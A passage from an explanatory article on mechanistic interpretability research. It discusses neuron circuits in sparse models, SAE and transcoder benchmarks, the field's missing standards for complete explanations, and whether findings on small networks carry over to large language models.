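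Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Without them, it falls to about a fifth of its normal value, so other neurons can still produce part of it. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

Each MLP's output is by construction a sum of eight known directions, so researchers can check whether a method finds them, which they can't do in ordinary language models. An SAE of the right size and sparsity found directions with an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones, while a transcoder reached 0.71. This was a nearly ideal case for the SAE, because its assumptions about the data were exactly true. The transcoder also did better under several other settings.

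Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons, much as superposition theory predicts. However, only the MLPs in this testbed are sparse. Its attention layers are ordinary, so the "known answer" covers only part of the computation.

### From small networks to large ones

These projects have no common standard for when an explanation is complete. Nanda and colleagues stopped when they could state the algorithm and follow it through training, Gao and colleagues when a small circuit proved necessary and sufficient, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim when a description predicted where a weight matters. The circuit for quotation marks meets Gao and colleagues' standard, but nobody has used it to estimate how often the model closes strings correctly, as ARC would require. The researchers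 would disagree about which puzzles are solved, even though they do not reject one another's results, and that is a serious gap in the field's shared standards.

Success on networks trained to be easy to interpret may not carry over to ordinary networks, because the training removes what makes ordinary networks hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model together with mappings between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. A similar edit for colons had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

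Failure to explain small networks does not automatically carry over to larger ones either. ARC argues that understanding its models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. But a network with 16 neurons may have to use every neuron for several purposes, and readers found that removing almost any neuron from the 432-parameter model badly hurt its accuracy. A larger network has more room to keep its computations separate, and Gao and colleagues found that their sparse models became both more capable and easier to interpret when made larger without adding nonzero weights.

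The explanation of modular addition has already had one such test. Work on small networks suggested that Llama would count months around a circle with period 12, but Feucht and colleagues found that it does ordinary addition, using circles with other periods. Researchers who knew the small networks would have recognised the parts but guessed the wrong algorithm.
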